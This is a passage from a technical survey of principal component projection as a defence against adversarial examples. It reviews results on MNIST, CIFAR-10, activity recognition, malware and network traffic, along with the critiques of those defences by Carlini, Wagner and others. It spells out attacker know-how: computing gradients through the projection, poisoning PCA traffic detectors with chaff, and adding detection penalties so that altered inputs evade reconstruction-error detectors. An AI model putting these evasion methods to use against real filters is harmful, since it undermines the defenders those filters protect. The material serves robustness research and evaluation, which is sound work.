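For the linear machine, Bhagoji and colleagues also plotted clean accuracy against the average size of the smallest change that fools it, with one point for each k. As k falls from 784, robustness at first rises several-fold while accuracy hardly drops, so the curve is nearly flat. It bends between k = 80 and k = 60, after which accuracy falls quickly and robustness barely improves. Reducing k from 60 to 40 lowers accuracy by 1.44 points, more than reducing it from 784 to 60 does.

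One would expect this kind of bend if the first components removed have large weights but carry little information about the class, while those removed later have small weights but carry a lot of it. The bend's position will depend on the data and the classifier, so a defender can't just reuse the k from MNIST.

Results on human activity recognition were less favourable. A linear classifier distinguished six activities, such as walking and sitting, using 561 features of smartphone motion data. The nine people in the test set did not appear in the training set. With 70 components kept (k = 70), white-box success at distortion 0.5 fell from 77.3% to 48.3%, and the distortion needed for 90% success rose from 0.65 to 0.93. The paper calls this a twofold increase, but it is about 1.4-fold. Clean accuracy fell from 96.67% to 94.37%, so errors on ordinary inputs rose by about 70%, while the distortion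 needed rose by 43%. Accuracy barely fell at k = 200 but was down to 94.60% at k = 90.

Anti-whitening, which shrinks low-variance components instead of deleting them, gave a better trade-off between robustness and accuracy on the small MNIST network. With c = 2, the one-step Euclidean attack succeeded on 17.06% of images at distortion 1.0 and 34.42% at 1.5, compared with 16.7% and 39.19% for projection with k = 40. Clean accuracy fell by 0.15 points to 97.32%, compared with a loss of 0.76 points for projection. With c = 3, clean accuracy was 96.83%.

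The network evidently did not learn to undo the transformation, perhaps because training changes the weights on the shrunken coordinates very slowly. Bhagoji and colleagues reported anti-whitening results only for the one-step attack, which exaggerated the benefit of projection, so the advantage might shrink under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

### Sparse components

Steunou and colleagues compared ordinary principal components with sparse ones. They extended their guarantee for linear classifiers to more than two classes. Suppose the classifier gives class j the score sⱼ = vⱼ·Wx + bⱼ, where W is the projection, and that class c has the highest score. A change δ can shrink the gap between s꜀ and sⱼ by at most the size of δ times a norm of Wᵀ(v꜀ − vⱼ). The verdict is therefore safe against every change smaller than

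r(x) = min over j ≠ c of (s꜀ − sⱼ) / ‖Wᵀ(v꜀ − vⱼ)‖

The attacker's limit determines which norm applies, as it does with two classes. The value r(x) is called the certified radius. No attack within this radius can succeed, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks the defender tried. Sparsity enlarges the radius for a given gap between scores, but it may also reduce that gap, so looking only at the denominator can be misleading.

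Steunou and colleagues trained small non-linear networks, with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, on 100 to 200 components of MNIST. The formula does not apply directly to these networks. Each sparse component used about 5% of the pixels, or roughly 39. The white-box attacks included the fast gradient sign method and 40-step projected gradient descent.

Under the fast gradient sign method with a maximum-norm distortion of 0.1, accuracy was below 80% with ordinary components and above 95% with sparse ones. At 0.2, accuracy was little better than chance with ordinary components and about 70% with sparse ones. According to the paper, the gap was even wider under the 40-step attack. Under Euclidean attacks on MNIST, the two kinds of component performed about equally for small changes and differed only for larger ones. This is roughly as expected, since sparsity does not by itself reduce the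 Euclidean norm.

The other task was to tell airplanes from frogs in greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Sparse components again did better, though only slightly against Square Attack, which alters random squares of the image and uses only the model's outputs. The smaller gap could mean that part of the white-box advantage came from gradients that were less useful to the attacker, but it could also reflect Square Attack's different search method.

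These results cover two easy tasks and small networks, with no unprojected network for comparison. They show that sparse components beat ordinary ones, but not how much either adds to an undefended classifier. Ordinary projection might also have done better with fewer components, because every run kept more than the 60 to 80 at which the linear machine's curve bends. Within the range tested, Steunou and colleagues saw the same trade-off as k varied, with more components giving higher clean accuracy and slightly lower robustness.

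### Projection combined with other defences

Bhagoji and colleagues hoped that projection would work alongside adversarial training, since a defender can apply both to the same network. Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, tested the combination and found that it worsened the results. They used a gated network, in which one part determines which units are active and another computes the output from those units. The gating part has only linear layers, so each gate opens or closes depending on which side of a flat boundary the input lies.

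The researchers built the projection into the input layer, so that the attacker's gradients passed through it, and widened the other layers to make up for the lost capacity. They trained the networks on 40-step attacks with a maximum-norm distortion of 0.3. Projection substantially reduced the adversarially trained networks' accuracy, both on clean images and under attack, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images.

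Rao and colleagues suggest that the two methods work in opposite ways. Principal component analysis finds a flat surface as close as possible to the data, while adversarial training pushes the gates' boundaries away from the data. The comparison is loose because the surface summarises the data, whereas a gate's boundary is where the network changes its behaviour, so data close to one need not be close to the other.

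A simpler explanation is that the fully connected network already performed poorly without projection. After adversarial training alone, its accuracy on MNIST was only 66.4% on clean images and 49.8% under attack, whereas a convolutional version reached 97.5% and 78.9%. A network that fits attacked images so poorly may need the information that projection removes. Still, Rao and colleagues also found that the gates' weights aligned less with the top principal components after adversarial training than after ordinary training, which counts against the conjecture that adversarial training does much the same thing as projection.

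*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* combines projection with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common class. Smoothing gives a radius R such that, with high confidence, no change shorter than R can alter the returned class. The paper adds the noise after projection instead of before. The guarantee then covers any change whose part inside the principal subspace is shorter than R, however large the part outside it. On CIFAR-10, keeping 450 components lowered accuracy from 87.8% to 85.8%. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, keeping 150 lowered it from 92.6% to 91.4%.

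In return, the median volume of the guaranteed region on CIFAR-10 grew by a factor of about 10¹²⁰². Because volume multiplies across 3,072 dimensions, this corresponds to stretching the region about 2.5-fold in each. R stayed about the same as with ordinary smoothing. An attacker who can choose the direction will choose one inside the principal subspace, where the guarantee is no stronger than before.

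### Time series, faces and malware

In *The Dilemma Between Data Transformations and Adversarial Robustness*, Alemany and Pissinou (2020) tested projection on a recurrent network, which processes sequences. The network had to recognise 12 physical activities from one person's recorded movements and vital signs, with 22 features at each moment. They used a white-box Carlini-Wagner attack under the maximum norm and compared three values of k.

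| Components kept | Clean accuracy | Distortion needed for 30% success | Change in robustness at distortion 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 97.93% | 0.51 | – |
| 18 | 98.80% | 0.76 | −43.90% |
| 11 | 96.71% | 0.40 | +24.39% |
| 6 | 95.00% | 0.34 | −60.98% |

The two measures of robustness rank the choices of k differently. Measured by the distortion an attacker needs for 30% success, 18 components were the best choice and 11 were worse than no projection. At distortion 0.80, only the projection onto 11 components helped. Alemany and Pissinou use the result at 0.80 to conclude that projection works if k is close to the data's intrinsic dimension (the smallest number of variables that can describe the data), which they estimate at 9 to 11. Because they tested only three values of k on one person's recordings, it is safer to conclude that the effect of projection depends on how much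 distortion the attacker can use.

The same experiments also tested a cruder method, which keeps the 11 original features with the most variance instead of 11 principal components. Clean accuracy fell to 91.32%, and the attacker succeeded 30% of the time with a distortion of only 0.15. The network was far easier to fool than with no transformation, even though the 11 features held 91.1% of the total variance.

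A face recognition system compares two images by a similarity score, so projection can harm it without changing any class label. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition*, added random noise to face images and projected them onto the first 200 components. This brought the scores of noisy images closer to those of clean ones, but it also shifted the scores of the clean images, which makes recognition less reliable. They then developed a method in which a neural network selects the components for each image.

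On malware data, the effect of projection varied with the type of classifier. *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) measured how much an attack reduced accuracy before and after projection, using more than 11,000 samples with over 260 features and 16 classes. Projection reduced this loss for a decision tree and a neural network, and slightly for a support vector machine. It increased the loss for a random forest, and increased it greatly for a nearest-neighbour classifier. Two methods that choose features by how well they predict the class gave more consistent protection, which fits the objection that principal component analysis ignores the labels.

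The attack in that study was crude, however, adding the same number to every feature of every sample after scaling the features to a common variance. If most of the features tend to rise and fall together, such a shift lies close to the first principal component, and projection would remove almost none of it. Meymani and Razavi-Far leave other evasion attacks to future work, so their results do not show how well projection would work against an attacker who tailors the change to each malicious file.

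## Attacks aimed at the projected classifier itself

An attacker who knows about the projection needs no new technique to get past it. The defended classifier computes f(Bx), so the matrix B acts as one more linear layer in front of f. For their white-box tests, Bhagoji and colleagues inserted B after the network's input layer and ran the standard attacks on the combined network.

### The gradient through a projection

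Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the inner classifier's own input, evaluated at Bx. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the original input:

∇ₓL(f(Bx), y) = Bᵀg

When B = Uₖᵀ, the gradient with respect to the input is Uₖg, a weighted sum of the first k principal components, so it lies in the principal subspace for any g. If the classifier takes the mapped-back image Px instead, the gradient is Pg, which also lies in that subspace. The attacker doesn't have to work out which directions the defender kept, because the gradient has no component along the others.

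A search that starts at x and adds multiples of this gradient does not change the residual. The Carlini-Wagner attack also penalises the length of the change, but this only shortens a change that already lies in the subspace.

If a change δ fools the classifier, its projection Pδ onto the principal subspace has exactly the same effect, because BPδ = Bδ. Pδ is also never longer than δ under the Euclidean norm. The smallest successful change under that norm therefore lies in the principal subspace, unless the limits on pixel values prevent it.

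Under the maximum norm, the attacker takes the sign of each entry of Bᵀg, and the resulting step usually has a part outside the subspace. The projection removes that part, but the attacker loses nothing by including it, because changing one pixel by the full allowance doesn't reduce the allowance for the others.

For a linear classifier with score v·Bx + b, the attacker doesn't even need to search. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is

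δ = −(v·Bx + b) · Bᵀv / ‖Bᵀv‖²

In the earlier example with two features, B has a single row, the first principal component, which is about (0.999, 0.040). With v = 1 and b = 0, the score at the class mean (2, 0.1) is about 2.0. The formula moves the input a distance of 2.0 along the component, to about (0.00, 0.02), and any further step in that direction fools the classifier. This change is ten times as long as the 0.20 needed without the defence, but it is just as easy to compute and always works. The undefended rule would still classify the new input correctly, with a score of about 0.8. Projection has made the classifier depend on the first feature instead of the second, so the attacker changes the first feature.

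### A test on 26 networks

If successful attacks depend on the last principal components, as the argument for projection holds, an attacker confined to the first k should need far more distortion. To test this prediction, Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the small fully connected network and trained 26 versions of it on MNIST, with k ranging from 9 to 784. Versions with more than 25 components classified at least 97% of clean images correctly, and those with fewer than 25 did worse. They then ran a targeted Carlini-Wagner attack on each version, including its projection step, and measured the mean Euclidean distortion.

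The version with k = 25 was the hardest to fool, requiring nearly three times as much distortion as the version that kept all 784 components. Bhagoji and colleagues had measured a smaller gain of 44% at k = 40, but the two figures are not directly comparable because theirs comes from untargeted attacks and refers to the distortion needed for 90% success. Both results show that projection makes this network harder to fool, even for a white-box attacker.

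Carlini and Wagner next found that almost any ordinary convolutional network with no defence was harder to fool than the k = 25 version. An undefended convolutional network also classified 99.5% of clean images correctly. Switching to one would therefore give a defender more robustness than projection does, with far fewer errors on clean images.

That comparison both changes the architecture and removes the projection. To separate the two effects, Carlini and Wagner trained a convolutional network on images that they had projected onto the first k components and mapped back to pixels, a variant that Bhagoji and colleagues had described but not adopted. With at least 25 components, the network reached 99% accuracy. Its error rate was roughly double that of an ordinary convolutional network trained on the original images, and it was no more robust.

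It is unclear why projection helps fully connected networks but not convolutional ones. One possible explanation, which neither paper tests, is that convolutional networks hardly have the weakness that projection repairs. Training barely changes a fully connected network's weights on pixels that are always black, but a convolutional filter applies the same few weights across the whole image, so training adjusts all of them.

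The test covered only MNIST, and Carlini and Wagner did not attack the linear machine. That machine's nearly sixfold gain remains valid because it was calculated from exact distances.

Neither paper reports on an attacker who knows about the projection but has to train a substitute network, which is closer to the position of someone attacking a commercial filter. Such an attacker needs to make larger changes to the input even when there is no defence. Carlini and Wagner trained two undefended MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and designed attacks on one to use against the other. These attacks succeeded 98% of the time, but with a mean distortion of 5.1, compared with 2.05 for a direct attack.

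### The dispute over the baseline

Bhagoji and colleagues wrote that their defence was meant to push adversarial inputs further from the originals, not to make them hard to compute, and that the success of known attacks was therefore no objection. The 26-model test confirms this claim for the fully connected network. Carlini and colleagues later made it a rule that researchers who attack a defence should evaluate it under its stated threat model. By that rule, this defence fails only if it does not increase the distance.

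Carlini and Wagner still concluded that the defence was not secure against white-box attacks, because they compared the best projected classifier with the best ordinary one. That comparison shows whether a defender has any reason to use projection, and for handwritten digits the defender has none. The evidence in favour of projection came from comparing one classifier with and without it, which shows only how projection affects that classifier.

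The second comparison also weakens some of the wider claims in the original paper. Bhagoji and colleagues presented the defence as applicable across classifiers and argued for including it as "a crucial component of any defensive measures". Yet the gain in their convolutional network was marginal, and they published no figures for it. They also noted that the best classifiers for image sets like MNIST use convolutional layers, which makes this exception the most important case for images.

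The first comparison is more useful where convolutional networks are not an obvious alternative, as in malware detection, where the features have no natural grid. Some defenders may also want a linear classifier because its weights are easy to inspect. For them, a sixfold increase in the distortion needed to evade the classifier is worth having if nothing simpler achieves it.

Stronger regularisation might achieve the same gain in robustness as projection. Tanay and Griffin found that a support vector machine with a heavier penalty on weights relies less on low-variance components. Bhagoji and colleagues argue that projection reaches trade-offs between accuracy and robustness that ordinary regularisation cannot, because regularisation penalises all components equally. But their plot of these trade-offs uses a single regularisation constant, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a defender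 could get by raising the penalty alone.

### Defences that only obstruct gradients

Many of the defences that adaptive attacks broke in the following years had a different flaw. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they hid useful gradients from attackers without making adversarial inputs rarer or farther from the original inputs. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

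A defence can obstruct the gradient in three ways:

- Shattered gradients arise when a step such as rounding has no usable derivative. The attacker runs the real step when computing the output but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation.
- Stochastic gradients arise when the defence alters the input or the network at random, so that the gradient for one random draw is misleading. The attacker averages over many draws.
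- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the defence runs a long chain of computations, along which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of another variable, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the chain.

Thermometer encoding shows that such a defence can fail completely. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros, like the column in a thermometer. When its designers attacked a CIFAR-10 network that used the encoding, the network kept 50% accuracy at a maximum-norm distortion of 0.031. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used a smooth approximation of the encoding to cut accuracy to 1% at about half that distortion and to zero at 0.031.

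An attacker can compute exact gradients through the projection, because the matrix B is fixed and the projection is deterministic and differentiable. The approximation trick, which treats the projection as if it left the input unchanged, is therefore unnecessary. An attacker who used it would follow g rather than Pg, and part of each step would fall outside the principal subspace. That part would use up some of the Euclidean limit without affecting the classifier's output.

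The measurements fit this account. According to Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, typical signs of obfuscated gradients include one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, attacks without access to the model that beat white-box attacks, and success rates that don't rise with distortion. By contrast, Bhagoji and colleagues found that the iterative Carlini-Wagner attack beat the one-step attack, the white-box attacker beat the oblivious one, and success rose with distortion. The extra distance they found for the fully connected network is real, which explains why it persisted under a second team's attack, but it was too small to make that network competitive with a convolutional one.

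Defense-GAN, one of the seven defences, is a nonlinear counterpart of principal component projection. It searches the possible outputs of a generative network for an image close to the input, and classifies that image instead. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found adversarial images among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect projection would return unchanged. Defense-GAN's search doesn't always do so, and their practical attack therefore succeeded only 45% of the time. Principal component projection is exact, so it lacks this accidental protection.

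### Adaptive tests that were too weak

Researchers responded to these failures by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still circumvented all 13 published defences they examined, using only known techniques. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

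One of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined closely resembles projection. It converts an image to frequency coefficients, keeps the k largest, converts the result back to pixels and passes it to a classifier trained on such images. Its designers aimed to stop attackers who change a few pixels by any amount, and reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST when the attacker could change 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues immediately doubted this result because earlier work had shown that changing 25 pixels can make people read a different digit.

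The designers had tested the defence only against oblivious attacks, which do not take it into account. Tramèr and colleagues put the compression step in front of the network as a differentiable function and attacked the two together. The median attack changed 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network in earlier work. Discarding coefficients again gave no measurable protection once the attacker could compute gradients through the compression.

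ME-Net, another of the 13 defences, drops pixels at random and then reconstructs the image, for example by treating it as a matrix and discarding its small singular values. On CIFAR-10, at a maximum-norm distortion of 8/255, it kept about 35% accuracy under its designers' own attack. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 15% by averaging the gradient over 40 random masks at each step. The accuracy of a version that also used adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that adversarial training achieves alone.

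They then removed the reconstruction step and attacked the classifier alone. To their surprise, they could not push its accuracy below 10%, although its designers had trained it without adversarial examples. Training on reconstructed images had apparently made the classifier slightly more robust. The same experiment could be useful for studying projection. If a network trained on projected images stayed robust without the projection, the benefit would come from what the network learned rather than from blocking part of the input.

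### Rules for testing a projection defence

Researchers now often begin with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that requires no tuning. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robust classifiers. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts: two automated forms of projected gradient descent, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and the gradient-free Square Attack.

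Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each defence needs its own, a view in tension with using a fixed set of attacks. Projection is an easy case because AutoAttack can be run on f(Bx), where gradients pass through the projection without any special design. A tester who instead attacks the undefended network and feeds the results to the projected one covers only an oblivious attacker. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying that attacker. They add that Carlini and Wagner regret not making this clear in their 2017 paper, and they discourage others from citing it to support such tests.

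The tester should also check that the attack is working. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether success still rises. They also recommend starting from several random points, which can reduce the distortion needed by 10%. Every attack should succeed when distortion is unlimited, and gradient-based attacks should do better than gradient-free ones. With projection, the tester can also check that a network trained on all d components is about as easy to fool as an undefended one.

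*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a stricter test. The tester modifies the defended classifier so that adversarial examples certainly exist, then runs the same attack. If the attack fails to find them, it is too weak to support any claim of robustness.

When several attacks are available, the tester should count an image as safe only if all of them fail on it. Averaging each attack's results separately can hide images on which one attack fails but another succeeds. Carlini and colleagues also advise extending the plot of attack success against distortion until success reaches 100%. On MNIST, the median Euclidean distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so a claim that fooling a classifier takes a median distortion above 9 is not credible.

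The choice of comparisons matters as much as the choice of attacks. A fair test of projection needs to compare the same architecture with and without it, and to include the most robust ordinary classifier for the task. Linear machines must also be tested at a range of regularisation strengths, and the data must be harder than MNIST. The tests by Bhagoji and colleagues mainly lacked a stronger baseline and a harder image set.

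*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, a 2026 paper, points out that an average such as 90% accuracy under attack gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. This matters for a spam or malware filter because an attacker with many harmful messages or files can submit whichever one needs the smallest change. The tester should therefore report both the mean distortion and how little distortion is enough to evade the classifier for the most vulnerable few per cent of inputs.

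## Detecting attacks by reconstruction error, and how attackers avoid detection

Projection throws the residual away before classification. A detector leaves the classifier as it is and raises an alarm when the residual is too large. For a centred input x it computes the reconstruction error

E(x) = ‖x − Px‖²

and flags x if E(x) exceeds a threshold τ. The defender usually sets τ using ordinary data, for example at the value that 1% of harmless inputs exceed. This requires no examples of attacks, so the detector might catch attacks that nobody has seen before. The classifier also keeps all the information in the input, so the only cost on unaltered inputs is false alarms.

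### Network traffic and poisoned training data

Network engineers used the residual to detect anomalies before anyone tried it on adversarial images. In *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (2004), Lakhina, Crovella and Diot looked for sudden changes in the traffic between two points of an internet backbone. Such a change affects every link along the route, but on any one link it may be too small to notice among the other traffic. They measured 49 links of a European commercial network and 41 links of an American academic one, so each ten-minute interval gave a point in 49 or 41 dimensions. Three or four principal components held the vast majority of the variance, because traffic on all the links followed a few common trends. A sudden change between two points doesn't follow these trends, so much of it ends up in the residual. The method consistently found the largest anomalies and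 raised very few false alarms.

The causes of traffic anomalies range from misconfigured routers to denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The test did not include attackers who shaped their traffic to fit the principal subspace. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues used a week of measurements from two backbone networks and found that the method is hard to tune in practice even without such attackers.

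In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested the poisoning attack described earlier, in which junk traffic (chaff) tilts the subspace during training. They also developed a defence against it.

Suppose the planned attack will run along a direction a that is one of the discarded components, with variance λₐ. Chaff along a with variance s², unrelated to the other traffic, raises the variance there to λₐ + s². Once this exceeds λₖ, the variance of the last component kept, a replaces that component in the principal subspace, and the later attack adds nothing to the residual. When the first few components hold nearly all the variance, λₖ can be far smaller than λ₁, so the attacker may not need much chaff. Even an amount too small to replace a component helps the attacker, because it increases the reconstruction errors in the training data and therefore any threshold the defender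 derives from them.

Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Integrity Attack Case Study*, show that a detector poisoned in this way can miss a later denial-of-service attack. As a remedy, they replace ordinary principal component analysis with a more robust way of estimating the subspace. This protects training, but it does not stop an attacker who manipulates only the input at the time of use.

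### Evasion in the two-feature example

In the earlier example with two features, the principal subspace is a line close to the first axis, so the residual is a single number. Its standard deviation over ordinary inputs is 0.067. The smallest attack on the undefended classifier has length 0.20 and moves the residual from 0.02 at the class mean (2, 0.1) to −0.18, about 2.7 standard deviations from zero. About 0.7% of ordinary inputs have a residual at least that far from zero. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% therefore detects this oblivious attack, but one with a rate of 0.5% misses it.

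An adaptive attacker can move the input along the principal component instead. The residual then stays at 0.02, so any threshold that accepts the original input also accepts the altered one. The change must be larger, 2.2 instead of 0.20, because the classifier has a much smaller weight along that component.

However, the attacker doesn't have to keep the residual fixed. The smallest undetected attack increases the residual to the threshold and gets the rest of the change in score by moving the input along the principal component. For an input at the class mean, this gives the following distances.

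| False positive rate | Largest residual allowed | Smallest undetected attack |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | 0.20 |
| 1% | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.79 |

With a 1% false positive rate, the detector makes the attacker's change only 7% longer. Making the change nearly three times as long requires a 5% false positive rate.

Images have hundreds or thousands of residual coordinates instead of one. Natural fluctuations tend to average out over them, so a crude attack can stand out much more clearly than it does here. The adaptive attacker can still avoid detection in the same way, by keeping the residual below the threshold and putting the rest of the perturbation in the principal subspace.

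### Zero error far from the data

A small reconstruction error does not even mean that an input resembles the training data. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, restate a proof that points with zero error exist at any distance from all the data. Take any k numbers as a column c and let a = Uₖc. The components are perpendicular and have length 1, so UₖᵀUₖ is the identity matrix and

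Pa = UₖUₖᵀUₖc = Uₖc = a

The point a therefore has no residual. For any training input x, the residual of x is perpendicular to the principal subspace, which gives

‖x − a‖² = ‖x − Px‖² + ‖Px − a‖² ≥ ‖Px − a‖²

The training set is finite, so every projection Px lies within some distance R of the origin. For any distance D, if c is large enough that ‖a‖ > R + D, then a is more than D away from every training input.

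In the two-feature example, the point (200, 8) has almost no residual, although the first feature of an ordinary input rarely exceeds 5. Limits on pixel values prevent such extremes in images. A defender could also flag inputs that are too far from the centre of the principal subspace. But this would not catch the adaptive attack described above, which moves the input from (2, 0.1) to about (−0.22, 0.01), a point between the two classes where both features have ordinary values.

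The proof also covers linear autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input to a few numbers and reconstruct the input from them. If all its layers are linear and training reaches the best solution, the network projects inputs onto the principal subspace, so the same points have zero error.

Nonlinear autoencoders can fail in a similar way. Many use units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Far enough from the training data, the same units stay active and the network behaves like a linear one, so the region of low error can extend well beyond that data. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7 and compressed each image to two numbers. They decoded a pair of numbers outside the range that the training images produced. The resulting image did not look like any of the three digits, but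 its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47.

This happened only in some runs, depending on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and the regions of low error sometimes vanished after one round of training and reappeared after the next. A defender who has only ordinary data cannot easily tell whether an autoencoder has this weakness, so Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for such images before relying on the autoencoder.

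### Component statistics in images

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, used the low-variance components differently. Their detector first whitens the image, dividing each coordinate zᵢ by √λᵢ. It then computes the variance of the last whitened coordinates within that one image, starting at the 700th component for MNIST and the 2,500th for CIFAR-10. Because whitened coordinates average about zero, this is close to the mean of

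zᵢ² / λᵢ

over those components. Reconstruction error adds up the zᵢ² without dividing, so it depends most on the discarded components with the largest variance. The whitened version gives every component equal weight on ordinary data, which makes it extremely sensitive to changes along components with almost no variance.

Detection performance here is the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing would give 50%. For the fast gradient sign method, this was 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (a set of small photographs). For an iterative attack, it was 100%, 92.8% and 92.4% respectively.

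Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector. They added terms to the attack's loss that rose without limit as the variance approached one standard deviation from its average on clean images. Under this constraint, they could not produce any adversarial MNIST digits and failed on 92% of CIFAR-10 images. They still warned that later attacks might bypass the detector completely.

Carlini and Wagner reproduced the MNIST result and looked for its cause. The last principal components consist mostly of the border pixels, which are almost always zero. The last 74 of the 784 components together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Ordinary attacks change the border slightly, and whitening greatly magnifies this change. This probably explains why Hendrycks and Gimpel found every fast-gradient digit more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average.

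The detector was therefore detecting a quirk of MNIST. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported 92.8%, but they used a different attack. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change that would fool the network, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel's iterative attack moved in fixed steps and kept only images that the network assigned to the target class with over 50% confidence. The earlier images may have contained larger changes.

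Carlini and Wagner then restricted the attack to the first k components, leaving the later, low-variance ones unchanged, and the detector did not flag the resulting images. Hendrycks and Gimpel's attack had probably failed because it still changed the low-variance components, where a tiny change is enough to fall outside the permitted range.

#### Components of hidden layers

Principal components can also describe a network's activations rather than its input. In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, Li and Li (2016) computed them for one layer of an image network, using 50,000 photographs and 4,000 adversarial images. Along the low-variance components, some adversarial images lay 5 or 10 standard deviations from the average. A classifier trained on these components distinguished adversarial images from normal ones with over 99% accuracy.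 But Li and Li abandoned it because these components contribute almost nothing to the network's classification, so an attacker who knew of the detector could remove the traces from them without weakening the attack.

Li and Li instead used a cascade of detectors on successive convolutional layers. At each layer, the cascade summarises the activations across the image by the average size of their normalised principal component coordinates, together with extreme values and percentiles. A linear support vector machine then labels the image normal or suspicious, and only suspicious images go on to the next layer. On two image networks, the cascade was right 83.4% and 90.7% of the time. Li and Li argued that attackers could not follow the detector's gradient, because some of these statistics have no usable gradient. Like the shattered gradients described earlier, this makes adversarial images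 harder to find but does not show that they are rare.

The cascade was weak even against an oblivious attacker. In Li and Li's initial experiments, the first stage could identify more than 80% of normal images as normal without mistaking any adversarial image for a normal one. But when Carlini and Wagner trained the detector on examples of their own attack and tested it on other examples of that attack, the first stage detected 62% of adversarial images on MNIST, with a false positive rate of 37%, and 56% on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 40%.

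They also reported false positive rates of 92% and 98% for the full cascade, but these figures assume that any one stage can reject an image. Li and Li instead count an image as adversarial only if every stage flags it. Under that rule, later stages would lower both the false positive rate and the share of attacks caught. The first-stage figures are the same under either rule, and they are already poor.

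#### Components of a single image

In *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020) computed separate principal components for each image by treating its rows as the data points. A photograph with 224 rows gives 224 components, and computing them requires no training set. Their detector removes components one at a time, starting with the lowest-variance one, and classifies the reconstructed image after each step. It records the number of components k at which the original label is no longer the network's top prediction, and the network's confidence p at that point. Adversarial and clean images tend to have different pairs (k, p), so a simple classifier can learn to separate them.

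Jere and colleagues tested three networks and three attacks, with 100 adversarial images for each combination. Detectors trained on one combination and tested on the others were right 93.36% of the time on average. All the attacks targeted the image network alone, so the result applies only to oblivious attackers.

Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022), in *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, repeated the experiment and found that accuracy depended heavily on the attack. A linear rule based on k and p was right 99% of the time for the Carlini-Wagner attack, but only 69.5% for the fast gradient sign method at a distortion of 0.03 and 58.5% for projected gradient descent at 0.05.

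Gupte and colleagues' explanation is that the Carlini-Wagner attack stops as soon as the wrong class narrowly overtakes the right one. The right class usually remains in second place, and removing a little detail brings it back to the top. Choosing the network's second-ranked class corrected 96.4% of these attacks. The detector may therefore recognise only attacks that stop early. If so, an attacker could avoid it by continuing until the wrong class had a larger lead, which the attack's margin κ controls. Gupte and colleagues also suspect that an attacker who knew of the defence could bypass it.

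### Adding detection to the attack's loss

Attackers do not need a new trick for each detector. If a detector flags inputs whose score D(x′) exceeds τ, the attacker can add a penalty for being detected to the usual Carlini-Wagner loss and minimise

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′) + d · max(D(x′) − τ, 0)

The new term becomes zero once the detector's score is below the threshold, so the attacker doesn't make the input look more normal than necessary. The attacker can set both c and d by binary search.

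Reconstruction error is an easy case. For centred inputs, D(x′) is ‖(I − P)x′‖², and its gradient is

2(I − P)x′

This gradient is twice the current residual, so a small step against it always shortens the residual. The attacker can also project every step onto the principal subspace, which leaves the residual of the original input unchanged. The penalty is more flexible than projection because the threshold limits only the residual's length, not its direction. The attacker can therefore replace some of an image's natural residual with changes that help fool the classifier.

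Carlini and Wagner used a penalty of this kind against a detector based on kernel density estimation, which measures how close the network's last hidden activations are to those of training images in the same class. They first found an image that fooled the classifier, then kept modifying it until it also passed the detector. On MNIST this raised the mean distortion from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10 the detector failed even without this second search, because in 80% of cases the adversarial image scored as more typical than the original.

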